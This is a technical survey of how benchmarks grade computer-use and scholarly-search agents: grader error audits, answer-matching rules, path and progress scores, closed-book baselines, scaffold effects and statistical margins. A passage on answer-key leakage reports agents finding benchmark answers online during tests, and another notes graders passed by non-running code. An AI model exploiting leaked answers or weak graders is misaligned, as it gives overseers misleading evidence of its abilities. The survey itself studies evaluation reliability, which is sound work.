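An ordinary program used as a grader can also pass or fail an episode wrongly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* covers 150 episodes that five benchmarks for web and desktop agents had marked as failures. Two language models read every trajectory, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Acceptable result rejected | Task impossible |
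|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. With a sample of this size, the true share could be between 10% and 22%. The measured share also depends on who checks the verdicts. On the 104 episodes that everyone reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, and one group of people marked 20.2%.

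The tasks differ from questions about papers and authors, so the percentage doesn't carry over to scholarly benchmarks, but the pattern may be more useful. WorkArena, which had no detected errors, checks particular fields in a business database, while WebArena, which had the highest share of wrongly rejected results, often compares text. A scholarly benchmark that asks for identifiers is closer to WorkArena in this respect.

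This audit looked only at failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved. *Veritas* partly fills that gap by running test answers through the official graders of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. The graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Of the flaws that a second model tried and failed to refute, 91 made the graders too lenient and 29 made them too strict. One grader searched a script for five text patterns, and a single line that never ran was enough to pass.

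An audit that treats the official grader's verdicts as correct can also underrate a new grader, because it counts the official grader's mistakes as the new one's. *VeriCUA* (2026) introduces a model-based grader and compares its verdicts with those of OSWorld's official grader. The new grader passed 28 episodes that the official one had failed, but the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

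### When errors change the ranking

Suppose that an agent is right on a share s of the questions, and that the grader passes a share u of wrong answers and fails a share v of right ones. The reported score is

`s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u`

If two agents have the same u and v, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − u − v, and their order stays the same. For the right-or-wrong judge that Feng and colleagues tested, u is about 0.03 and v about 0.20, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 7.7.

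Grading errors are more harmful when their rate differs between agents. For example, agent A might be right 70% of the time and answer in sentences, while agent B is right 60% of the time and gives bare names. If a strict grader fails 42% of A's right answers and 10% of B's, and passes no wrong ones, A scores 41% and B scores 54%. Repeating the test on more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Checking a small sample of the grader's verdicts on each agent by hand would reveal the problem, if the sample included both passes and failures.

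### A rule for each kind of answer

The right rule depends mostly on what the agent hands in.

| Answer | Suitable rule | Example of an error to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Exact match | Failing an old identifier for a merged record |
| Name | Normalised match with aliases, then a judge for the rest | Failing "清华大学" |
| Number | Compare values, with a stated tolerance | Failing "1,200" when the key has "1200" |
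| List | Precision and recall, preferably over identifiers | Passing a list that contains everything |
| Free text | LLM judge tested against people | Failing a true statement missing from the gold answer |

When the answer is an identifier, the grader should first follow any redirects, so that two identifiers for the same record match. It should not give partial credit, because an identifier with one wrong digit belongs to a different record.

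When the answer is a name, a match with an accepted name is strong evidence that it is right. In the development data of Feng and colleagues, a judge that relied on the gold answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66. A simple string comparison can therefore accept the answers that match, and the judge can score the rest. The comparison should cover the whole answer, since a substring match would also accept "Not Tsinghua University".

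For numbers, the grader should convert both answers to values before comparing them. *TimeWarp* includes a parser that can read "57.7 million" and "thirteen", and it requires equality unless a task specifies a tolerance. Equality is reasonable for a citation count in a frozen database, but a count that the agent has to estimate from a graph needs some tolerance, which the question should state. Very small numbers are easy to guess. In the Wikipedia puzzles of Kim and colleagues, every answer is a single digit, so an agent that picks a digit at random has a 10% chance of being right.

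Free-text answers can rarely be scored without a judge, but the designers can make the judge's task easier by breaking the gold answer into separate facts and asking about each one, providing the records that the agent retrieved, and deciding in advance whether to deduct marks for extra true information. AISE-Bench's correctness score penalises information that the gold answer doesn't support, which suits a user who wants a short answer more than one who wants a survey of a field.

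## Scoring the path to the answer

An answer score doesn't show how an agent reached its answer. An agent that names Tsinghua as the university of *ReAct* author Shunyu Yao may have read his profile, remembered the fact, or fetched the profile of a different Shunyu Yao who also studied there. A path score is based on the trajectory and is meant to distinguish these cases, usually by comparing the agent's calls with the gold path. But many questions have several good paths, and most benchmarks record only one.

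### SoAyBench's five outcomes

Wang and colleagues put each SoAyBench attempt into one of five categories. The "path" here is the sequence of call names, without their arguments.

| Outcome | Path | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Same as the gold path | Right |
| Different solution | Different | Right |
| Wrong solution | Different | Wrong |
| Wrong program | Same as the gold path | Wrong, although the program ran |
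| Execution error | Any | None, because the program or the network failed |

Accuracy is the share of attempts in the first two categories, so an agent loses nothing by taking another path to the right answer. The overall score gives more weight to questions with longer gold paths. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies on questions that need one, two and three calls (or "hops"), then

`Score = (1·A₁ + 2·A₂ + 3·A₃) / 6`

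For the best model, the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, this gives (98.61 + 2 × 83.08 + 3 × 97.22) / 6 = 92.74, which agrees with the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 91.24, probably by mistake. Three-call questions carry half the weight in the score but make up only about a third of the test. The weighting makes little difference here, since the model's unweighted accuracy is 90.4%.

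### Eighty right answers off the gold path

GPT-3.5 with tree search often answered one-call questions correctly without following the gold path. Of 144 such questions, it answered 84 (58.3%) correctly but matched both the gold path and the gold answer on only 4 (2.8%). A rule that required the gold path would have rejected 80 of the 84 correct answers.

The gold path for a one-call question is a single search, so an agent that also opens a profile to check the result has taken a different path. Tree search makes extra calls more likely, because the agent can back up and try another branch. Even so, the results table lists "different solution" under "error rate", although the accuracy formula counts it as a success.

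On the whole test of 792 questions, the standard GPT-3.5 answered 334 correctly, 41 of them by the gold path. A version with a longer context window answered 336 correctly, 185 of them by the gold path. The longer-context version followed the gold path far more often but answered only two more questions correctly.

The categories are more useful for understanding failures. Code Llama failed on 76 questions, and in 64 of these its sequence of calls was right but its program was faulty. Its developers should therefore work on its code before its planning. ToolLLaMA failed on 664 questions, and 338 of those failures were execution errors, so the first step would be to get its calls to run.

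However, the category names can mislead about the cause of an error. A program that takes the wrong Shunyu Yao from the search results makes the right calls in the right order, so its wrong answer counts as a "wrong program". ChatGPT extracts the tree-search agents' answers from their prose. If an agent took a good alternative route but ChatGPT extracted its answer incorrectly, the result would look like a "wrong solution".

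### What AISE-Bench measures

Zhang and colleagues use five measures of the process, some of which also compare arguments:

- *Graph edit distance* treats each plan as a graph of call names in order of execution. It counts the changes that would turn the agent's graph into the gold one, so lower is better.
- *Parameter accuracy* compares the arguments step by step. Single values must match exactly, and lists earn credit for the items they share. A step that appears in only one of the two plans scores zero. The result is an average over steps and then over questions.
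- *Execution success* is 1 if every step runs without error and 0 otherwise.
- *Partial completion* is the share of steps that the agent completes.
- *Fuzzy parameter F1* is the looser rule for arguments described earlier, which ignores differences such as the language of a name. It pairs calls by name and position, then computes F1 over their arguments.

Suppose the gold path for the question about Lianqi Dong is to search for the author by name and university, then fetch the profile. An agent enters the university's name in Chinese, fetches the right profile, makes one extra paper search with two arguments, and answers correctly. If a step's score is the average of its arguments' scores, the agent would get these results.

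| Measure | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graph edit distance | At least 1 | One extra call |
| Parameter accuracy | 0.50 | The three steps score 0.5, 1 and 0 |
| Execution success | 1 | No step failed |
| Partial completion | 1 | No step failed |
| Fuzzy parameter F1 | 0.75 | All three gold arguments match, but the agent supplied five |

Fuzzy matching forgives the Chinese name but not the extra search.

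### Poor paths and good answers

The table compares the seven systems that ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The last column combines the judges' marks for correctness and completeness.

| System | Edit distance | Parameter accuracy | Fuzzy parameter F1 | Judged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAY2PROMPT | 1.53 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.610 |
| ReAct | 4.83 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.597 |
| AvaTaR | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.597 |
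| DRAFT | 1.33 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.585 |
| Benchmark's workflow | 1.29 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.561 |
| SoAy | 1.31 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.520 |
| CodeAct | 1.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.513 |

ReAct has by far the longest edit distance and the lowest parameter accuracy, yet only PLAY2PROMPT's answers rated higher.

ReAct's low parameter accuracy may have more to do with how many calls it makes than with their arguments. If a gold path has three calls and an agent makes all three perfectly plus four others, its parameter accuracy is 3/7, or 0.43. The extra calls therefore count against it in both edit distance and parameter accuracy. Some of those calls may be wasteful, but a step-by-step agent also needs extra calls to recover from an empty search.

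ReAct may also have filled gaps from the model's memory, and the path scores can't distinguish this from a good alternative route. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several routes may lead to the same answer. They use edit distance to measure how close a plan is to a concise reference plan, not how good it is.

#### Are arguments the bottleneck?

Across the 12 tool-using systems, partial completion ranges from 0.82 to 0.95 and fuzzy parameter F1 from 0.15 to 0.42. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can complete most steps but filling in arguments accurately remains a major bottleneck. The gap between the two measures is only weak evidence that arguments are the main problem, although bad arguments do cause some failures, such as the search for gender-studies scholars that returned an empty list.

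A call that runs without error and finds the right paper counts as complete, but it gets no credit for its keywords if they differ from the gold ones. The fuzzy score is nearly the same for six of the seven Gemini systems, although their answer scores range from 0.51 to 0.61, and it puts one of the best far below the rest. Across all 12 systems, its correlation with the judged answers is about −0.08. Twelve systems with different models and scaffolds are too few to rule out a real effect, but the results don't support the claim that better arguments explain better answers.

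Fuzzy parameter F1 is lower than parameter accuracy for nine of the 12 systems, even though a more lenient comparison should raise the scores. The cause must be how the fuzzy measure pairs and counts the calls, so comparing the two measures doesn't show how many mismatches are only differences in wording.

Partial completion is also hard to interpret. ReAct ran every step without error on 99.3% of questions, so its average share of completed steps should be at least 99.3%, but the published figure is 90.1%. The two measures presumably count different steps, perhaps the agent's own steps in one and the gold path's in the other.

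A direct test of the bottleneck would give agents the gold arguments and see how much their answers improved.

### Credit for partial progress

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, give credit for what an agent has achieved instead of comparing its whole sequence of calls with a gold one. For most of their tasks, they define K subgoals and calculate the *progress rate* after step t as

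`r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) · Σ f(s_i, g_k)`

The sum runs over the subgoals, and f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if the state at step i meets subgoal k and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum means an agent keeps credit for its progress even if it later makes a mistake. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, the researchers instead measure how closely the current state resembles the goal.

One of the tasks, Tool-Query, includes a database of computer-science papers and authors. Annotators list the calls that each question requires, and the outputs of those calls become the subgoals. For the question about the first author's school, the subgoals might be the paper's identifier, its author list and the author's profile. An agent that found the first two but fetched the wrong profile would have a progress rate of 2/3.

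Detours don't lower the score, but the agent still has to obtain every required output. That requirement is fair in AgentBoard because its designers made sure that no call could be replaced by others. AISE-Bench doesn't meet that condition, since its two paper searches can find the same paper.

The progress rate can distinguish models with similar success rates, and it can also help developers find a fault. On Tool-Query, CodeLlama-34B made more progress than CodeLlama-13B (60.0% against 52.5%) but succeeded less often (13.3% against 25.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to call `finish`. Its developers could therefore focus on how it ends an episode, though a user would still have got more answers from the smaller model. Llama 2 70B reached 48.3% progress on the same task but never succeeded, so an agent with a respectable progress rate can still be useless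 in practice.

To check the measure, four of the paper's authors rated progress in 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks, without seeing the automatic scores. Their average ratings correlated with the progress rate at above 0.95 on every task. This is impressive, but the authors had also labelled the subgoals, so they probably had the same steps in mind when they rated the trajectories. Independent raters would provide stronger evidence.

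### Separate scores for pages and tools

Kim and colleagues score an agent's path through their Wikipedia puzzles in two ways. The first score is the share of required pages that the agent opened. The second is the share of tool steps for which it called all the expected tools, such as one that finds a place's coordinates and another that looks up the elevation.

They use these scores to classify wrong answers. If the agent opened fewer than half of the required pages, they count a navigation error. If it opened at least half of the pages but completed fewer than half of the tool steps, they count a tool-use error. They count the rest as calculation errors. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini in the Codex software.

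| Outcome | Chains | Branching questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33.1% | 30.7% |
| Navigation error | 30.9% | 47.3% |
| Tool-use error | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Calculation error | 27.4% | 18.2% |

The order of these tests makes tool-use errors look rarer than they are, because an episode with both kinds of error counts only as a navigation error. The tool score also depends only on which tools the agent called, not on the inputs it gave them. In one episode, the agent opened only 1 of 14 required pages but got a perfect tool score, because it had used every expected tool on information from the wrong pages. This score shows only that the agent chose the right tools, though Kim and colleagues describe it as perfect tool competence.

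The classification works better for calculation errors. On one easy puzzle, the agent opened every page, called every tool and got 88% of the intermediate values right, but answered 3 instead of 5. In about a fifth of its episodes on chains, it got at least 80% of the intermediate values right and still gave the wrong answer. Checking the arithmetic would probably help more than improving the search, but a developer who saw only these final answers might work on the search instead.

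Kim and colleagues also found that more than 98% of the agent's calls were valid in both successful and failed episodes, so the share of valid calls is almost no help in predicting whether this agent will answer correctly. Failed episodes averaged more calls, 21.7 against 16.5, and many of the extra calls explored the wrong pages, so a long path is often a sign of trouble for this agent.

#### Right answers with most of the path missing

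On the branching questions, between 45% and 58% of each agent's right answers came from episodes in which it had opened fewer than 30% of the required pages. If those answers were counted as wrong, accuracy would fall from about 31% to between 14% and 17%.

Kim and colleagues argue that these answers are not lucky guesses. The agents got 61% of the intermediate values right in such episodes, and the clues sometimes reveal enough for an agent to use a tool without opening the intended page. One agent solved a 35-step puzzle after opening about 1 of 11 pages, computing 80% of the intermediate values with maps and other tools. Its low page score therefore penalizes it for finding a shortcut that the designers had missed.

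The results by difficulty suggest that the agents may still be guessing some answers. All five answered the hardest branching questions correctly more often than the easiest, even though they opened far fewer of the required pages. The table shows results for GPT-5.4-mini in mini-swe-agent, a simpler scaffold.

| Branching questions | Correct | Required pages opened | Tool steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
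| Easiest | 24.0% | 63.6% | 52.3% |
| Hardest | 34.2% | 21.7% | 20.7% |

An agent that skipped about four-fifths of both the pages and the tool steps is unlikely to have worked out a third of the answers. Some digits may occur as answers much more often than others, so that guessing succeeds more often than the 10% expected from random digits. Accuracy alone would make the hardest questions look easier, but the path scores show that the puzzles or their answers need checking.

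### When a different path is a fault

*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) and *DynSTEER* (2026) both argue that comparing an agent's path with a single gold path penalises valid alternatives. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives two examples of such alternatives: independent read-only calls can run in a different order, and a `limit` argument can vary without making the result wrong.

Customer-service benchmarks such as TAU-bench can avoid the problem by checking the final state of the database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that this check passes any path that reaches the target state, but overlooks efficiency and intermediate steps. Agents in scholarly benchmarks only read data and leave the database unchanged, so these benchmarks can't use the check and need a more tolerant way to compare paths.

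An evaluation can require certain calls without requiring the whole sequence to match. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) reports both an exact-match score and an inclusion score, which checks whether the agent called the required tools in the right order. The inclusion score should allow extra checks, but an agent that used a different tool for the same job could still fail.

*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, merges at least two successful runs of a task into a branching reference. The run being scored is never one of them. A similar reference for AISE-Bench could have one branch starting with AMiner and another starting with Google Scholar. A run would still lose points for taking a good route that none of the earlier runs had taken.

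An LLM judge is more flexible because it can accept routes that nobody foresaw, but its own errors affect the path score. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to treat the reference path as one possible solution and to accept other tools or a different order of steps if they complete the task. The prompt still requires it to penalise invalid arguments, missing steps and unsupported conclusions.

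Some tests can reasonably fail an agent for how it reached a correct answer. *GroundEval* (2026) argues that the path to the evidence is part of the answer when a task restricts which information an agent may use. For example, an agent that must answer from records available in September 2023 breaks the rules if it uses a later record, even if its answer matches the key. Tests can also reasonably fail an agent that answers from memory when users need to trace the answer to a source.

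*CostBench* (2025) makes cost part of the task, since agents must find the cheapest plan. In its worked example, the gold plan has two calls and the agent makes three different ones. Replacing two calls and deleting the third turns the agent's plan into the gold one, so the edit distance is 3. All three calls are valid, but the agent fails the task because its plan costs more than necessary.

Most scholarly questions don't set such conditions. If the answer is right and the evidence is sound, an agent shouldn't lose marks for searching again in another language or checking for a namesake, though efficiency may deserve a separate score. The path is much more informative when the answer is wrong, because it can show whether the agent missed a record, misread it or failed to submit what it had found. Evaluations should therefore report path scores separately for right and wrong answers, as SoAyBench's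 five categories allow.

Checking the records an agent retrieved, instead of the exact calls it made, would also help. For the question about the first author's school, the grader could check whether the trajectory contains the *ReAct* paper and the profile whose identifier appears first in the paper's author list. This test would allow either search engine and any number of extra checks. It would also catch an agent that relied only on the wrong Shunyu Yao's profile, even if the agent made the same sequence of calls as the gold path and gave the right answer.

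## What a score measures

An agent that averages 0.61 on AISE-Bench may be good at finding records and following links. It may also have remembered many of the answers, run in a scaffold that suited its model, or had an easy set of questions. *Construct validity* is how well a score reflects the ability a test is meant to measure. Even a test with a good search engine, a reliable grader and no ungraded episodes can have low construct validity.

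### What the model already knows

The simplest way to check how much a model answers from memory is the *closed-book baseline*, its score on the same questions without tools. Zhuang and colleagues found that ChatGPT without tools correctly answered 5.6% of ToolQA's easy questions and 2.0% of its hard ones. With tools, it scored 36.8% and 8.2%, so most of its correct answers depended on the tools.

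ChatGPT remembered even less than its 5.6% score suggests. ToolQA has eight sets of 100 easy questions, and ChatGPT got 41 of its 45 right answers on two of them and four on the other six. Of the 41, 26 were on school maths problems, which need reasoning more than memory. Zhuang and colleagues had picked these problems because ChatGPT had failed to solve them, yet it later solved 26, so one failure is poor evidence that a model can't answer a question. The other 15 were on Yelp questions, and some of those may have come from the template that contains its own answer.

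A closed-book score applies only to the models tested. ToolQA's data was probably new to 2023 models, but later models may have learned from the same public sources or from ToolQA's published answers.

On HotpotQA, by contrast, Yao and colleagues found that the agent with Wikipedia scored 27.4%, while the same model scored 29.4% when it reasoned without tools and 28.7% when it simply answered. Wikipedia seems to have been useless, but the averages hide how many answers changed. Let A be the agent's score and C the closed-book score. If g is the share of questions that the model gets right only with tools, and l the share that it gets right only without them, then

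`A − C = g − l`

A difference of −2 points could mean that tools corrected no answers and spoiled 2%, or that they corrected 20% and spoiled 22%. They corrected at least some, since voting among 21 answers from memory scored 33.4% and both methods of combining that vote with the Wikipedia agent scored higher. A benchmark could easily report the shares corrected (g) and spoiled (l) alongside the two averages.

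On FEVER, the agent with Wikipedia scored 60.9% and the model without it 56.3%. Yao and colleagues note that true and false claims there may differ only slightly, so looking up the exact fact matters more. A low score with tools can also mean that the model is unfamiliar with the format. On HotpotQA, the tool-using method was the worst of four when the researchers only prompted smaller models, but the best after they trained those models on 3,000 examples of each method.

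*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) repeats the closed-book check with newer models on difficult web questions. It then has agents search the BrowseComp-Plus collection without any of the documents that support the answers. It also introduces 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. The table shows four of the models. The middle columns count a question as right if any of four attempts succeeds, and the last two columns average the attempts.

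| Model | No tools | Search without the evidence | BrowseComp | Recent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 62.4% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | 61.4% | 38.3% |

A model answering from memory scores higher with four attempts than it would in a normal test. If MiniMax's attempts were independent, its average on a single attempt could be as low as 14%, which is still high for questions that are supposed to require hours of searching.

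Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents search mainly to confirm their guesses, and supports that with the finding that more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. But an agent that drops a guess because it can't find support may be doing what a user wants. The low scores with a useless search engine show that agents don't fall back on memory, which is a fault only if the user would accept an unsupported answer.

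Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the recent questions, so memory was almost no help. People solved about the same share of these questions (31%) as of BrowseComp's (30%), but the agents scored roughly 14 to 36 points lower on these than on BrowseComp. The paper argues that the models that relied most on memory lost the most, but its figures support this only weakly. Across the six models with both figures, the correlation between closed-book score and points lost is about 0.3, and GLM 5.1 lost more than MiniMax despite a much lower closed-book score.

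The newest models can answer some questions almost as well from memory as an agent can by searching. The agent in *MagTrace* (2026) searches scientific papers for the magnetic structure of materials. It clearly beat the closed-book baseline with two of the four models tested, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also averaged higher with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but those differences could have been due to chance. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could recall details of some materials that Sonnet 5 could not.

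A private copy of a database allows a more direct test than waiting for new facts. A tester could change the school in Shunyu Yao's profile, along with every other record that mentions it, and then ask where he studied. An agent that answers with the new school has read the profile, and one that answers "Princeton" has probably relied on memory. Testers could also rename people and papers throughout the copy, as long as they leave enough shared names and spelling variants to keep the search difficult. But renaming also removes useful background knowledge, such as which Chinese characters belong to which Yao. Part of ToolQA is close to this design, since ChatGPT invented the people and events in its set of personal agendas. Without tools, ChatGPT answered none of the set's 100 easy questions, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

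### Finding the answer key online

An agent with web access may find the benchmark and its answers online. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the gold answer in a preprint or on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Answers can also leak through the scaffold. The worked examples supplied with one TAU-bench agent included real test questions. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded that agent from their analysis.

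In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such leaks help on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three kinds of leak: search results from sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, pages with the wording of the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. Only the last kind consistently helped. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found such pages for 24% of the questions and got about 95% of those questions right.

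Leaving out those questions lowers its accuracy from 87.3% to about 85%. It scored 72.5% on the full set without web search, so leaked answers probably explain only a small part of its gain from searching. The researchers' highest estimate of inflation, 4%, comes from 149 biology and chemistry questions. It appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which it found no benchmark-related pages (20.8%). But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149, and without those three it would score 23.3%. The rest of the difference may be due to chance or to differences in how hard the questions are.

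A high leakage rate doesn't always mean an inflated score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. On BrowseComp, correcting for newly detected leaks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's best score by only about a quarter of a point, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

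Whether a page counts as a leak depends on what the test is for. An agent called Valyu had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the medical database PubMed. Finding the source article is a shortcut in a test of medical reasoning, but it is what the agent is supposed to do in a test of literature search.

Agents restricted to a scholarly API are much less likely to find an answer key. The AISE-Bench paper prints several gold answers, but the benchmark's paper-detail call returns only an abstract. However, Zhang and colleagues also publish their questions and answers, so future models may learn them in training.

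### One model, seven scaffolds

AISE-Bench tests Gemini 3 Pro in seven scaffolds, which gives a rare view of how the scaffold affects scores. The model's judged answers score between 0.51 and 0.61 across these scaffolds on the combined measure of correctness and completeness. The benchmark also tests six models in its own workflow.

| Model in the benchmark's workflow | Judged answer | Valid output format |
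|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.56 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.49 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 85% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.36 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.35 | 15% |

Changing Gemini's scaffold moves its score by up to 0.10, more than the gap between Gemini and Qwen. A reader who compared Gemini in one scaffold with Qwen in another could easily mistake a difference between scaffolds for a difference between models.

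The two models with the lowest scores also broke the format rules most often. The rules require a JSON object with numbered citations that match its list of references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be bad at scholarly search, or this workflow may suit it badly. Finding out would require running it in the other scaffolds. The benchmark covers 12 of the 42 possible combinations of six models and seven scaffolds. It tests every model in one scaffold and every scaffold with one model, so it can't show whether the best scaffold for Gemini is also the best for Claude.

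Kapoor and colleagues found that, on a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. On the same benchmark, BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that if a scaffold runs on only one benchmark, a high score could mean that the scaffold is good in general or that it suits that benchmark. To tell which, evaluators have to run at least some scaffolds on several benchmarks. Adding questions to the original benchmark wouldn't help.

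Small experiments can exaggerate scaffold effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests three models in four scaffolds on TAU-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but that is only four of the 15 tasks. Chance variation between runs was about 13 points, or two tasks. But the ReAct scaffold came last with all three models, which is better evidence of a scaffold effect than the size of any one gap.

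A larger experiment suggests that the instructions in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks that involve running specialised models. They varied the instructions, from the task alone to a full recipe, along with the size of the agent's own model, the time limit and two other settings. They tested every combination five times. Instructions had the largest effect on the three tasks where the specialised model was the better choice. These were coding tasks, and a scholarly API needs less explanation, so the effect may be smaller there. But two benchmarks could still rank the same models differently if one describes its API calls in detail and the other barely describes them.

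### Right according to AMiner

Perplexity's research agent scored 0.40 on AISE-Bench's combined measure, and Metaso, another web research system, scored 0.28. Every scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the web systems did worse because they lacked a richer set of tools.

Another explanation is that the answer key comes from the benchmark's own calls, so an agent that uses those calls is much more likely to find the same papers and scholars. Perplexity was competitive only on questions about venues, such as journals and conferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that information about venues is easier to find on the web. AMiner and the web may also be more likely to agree about a journal than about which papers best represent a topic.

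Another case concerns the historian John King Fairbank's research on China's political system. The gold answer lists his main books, with a note that none deals directly with the subject, so a reader would have to extract his views from several works. The agent DRAFT instead answered that Fairbank stressed the continuity of Confucian and imperial traditions and saw modern political change largely as a response to the West, a view that scholars later revised. The answer included no academic links, and Zhang and colleagues list it as a failure. A student might well learn more from it than from the gold answer, but would have no easy way to check it.

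Zhang and colleagues don't address this objection directly, but their stated aim implies a reply. They want to test whether agents can ground their answers in sources, and they criticise earlier benchmarks whose free-form answers make it hard to tell whether any source supports them. This aim is sensible for a scholarly search service, because an unsupported answer is of limited use to somebody who has to cite it, even if it happens to be right.

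This reply justifies penalising DRAFT for its missing links, but not penalising a web system that cites good sources outside AMiner. In a fairer comparison, experts would check each answer against the sources it cites, without seeing the gold answer. If Perplexity still did badly, the cause would be its search or writing. If it did much better, the original score mainly measured agreement with AMiner.

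### How much could be chance

AISE-Bench's main results come from 150 questions, and another 150 from the same source would give somewhat different scores. For an average of p over n questions, the 95% margin is at most

`1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ) = 1.96 · √( 0.61 · 0.39 / 150 ) ≈ 0.08`

The 8-point margin assumes that every answer earns either 0 or 1. Judges can also give part marks, which usually bring the scores closer together and make the margin smaller, so 8 points is an upper limit. PLAY2PROMPT has the highest correctness, 0.61, but it leads AvaTaR by only 0.6 points and ReAct by 1.8, far less than the margin.

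Comparing the margins of two separate scores can be too pessimistic, though, because every agent answered the same questions. If the sample happens to be hard, it probably lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. A *paired comparison* uses this by subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each question. The standard error of the average difference is

`SE = √( (s_A² + s_B² − 2 · r · s_A · s_B) / n )`

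where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two agents' scores across questions, and r is the correlation between those scores. With the largest possible spread, the 95% margin on the difference is about 11 points if r is 0 and 5 points if r is 0.8. PLAY2PROMPT's lead of almost 10 points over CodeAct would therefore be inconclusive in the first case and clear in the second. Its lead over AvaTaR would remain unclear in both. The calculation needs scores for each question, which benchmarks should publish for every agent.

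Resampling gives a similar result without a formula. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of agents that tune machine-learning models, repeatedly draws a new set of tasks from the original ones and recalculates the difference between two methods. If the middle 95% of these differences includes zero, a different selection of tasks could change which method scores higher.

The same agent can also score differently on the same questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on a coding benchmark and found that scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted even at a temperature of 0, the setting that is supposed to make a model's output least random. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they found that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs and a 1-point improvement about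 36, because halving the difference requires four times as many runs.

Wiedmann and colleagues found even more variation. In 42% of their configurations, the agent finished the task in some of the five runs but not in others. Looking up a scholar involves fewer steps than their coding tasks, so its results may vary less, but an agent still has many chances to take a different path when it searches.

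Repeating a test reduces only part of the uncertainty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation across repeated attempts from variation across tasks. In a simple version, with n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average is

`Var = V_q / n + V_r / (n · k)`

where V_q is the variation between questions and V_r the variation between runs. Suppose that V_q is 0.15 and V_r is 0.09. With 150 questions, one run has a margin of about 8 points, five runs about 6.6, and an unlimited number still about 6.2. A single run on 600 questions has a margin of only 4. More runs help most when somebody wants to know how an agent performs on these exact questions, and more questions help most when the aim is to predict how it would do on others.

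### Other databases and other users

An agent's score on one database may be precise and still be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. In ToolQA, the same GPT-3 agent correctly answered 90% of the easy questions about coffee prices, 61% of those about flights, 28% of those about the DBLP graph of papers and authors, and 3% of those about machine-learning papers in SciREX.

The ranking of the models can also change. On ToolQA's hard questions, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-3 overall, but on the hard DBLP questions, GPT-3 scored 19% and GPT-3.5 only 5%. With 100 questions each, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who used the overall score to choose between them for a scholarly database would have picked the wrong model.

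Rankings also transfer imperfectly between more similar tests. In *LiveBrowseComp*, model rankings on BrowseComp had a correlation of 0.87 with rankings on its Chinese counterpart and 0.74 with rankings on the recent questions. With only 11 models, the difference between these correlations could be due to chance, but some models' ranks changed considerably. DeepSeek V3.2 scored lowest of all 11 on BrowseComp but outscored five of the other six open models on the recent questions.

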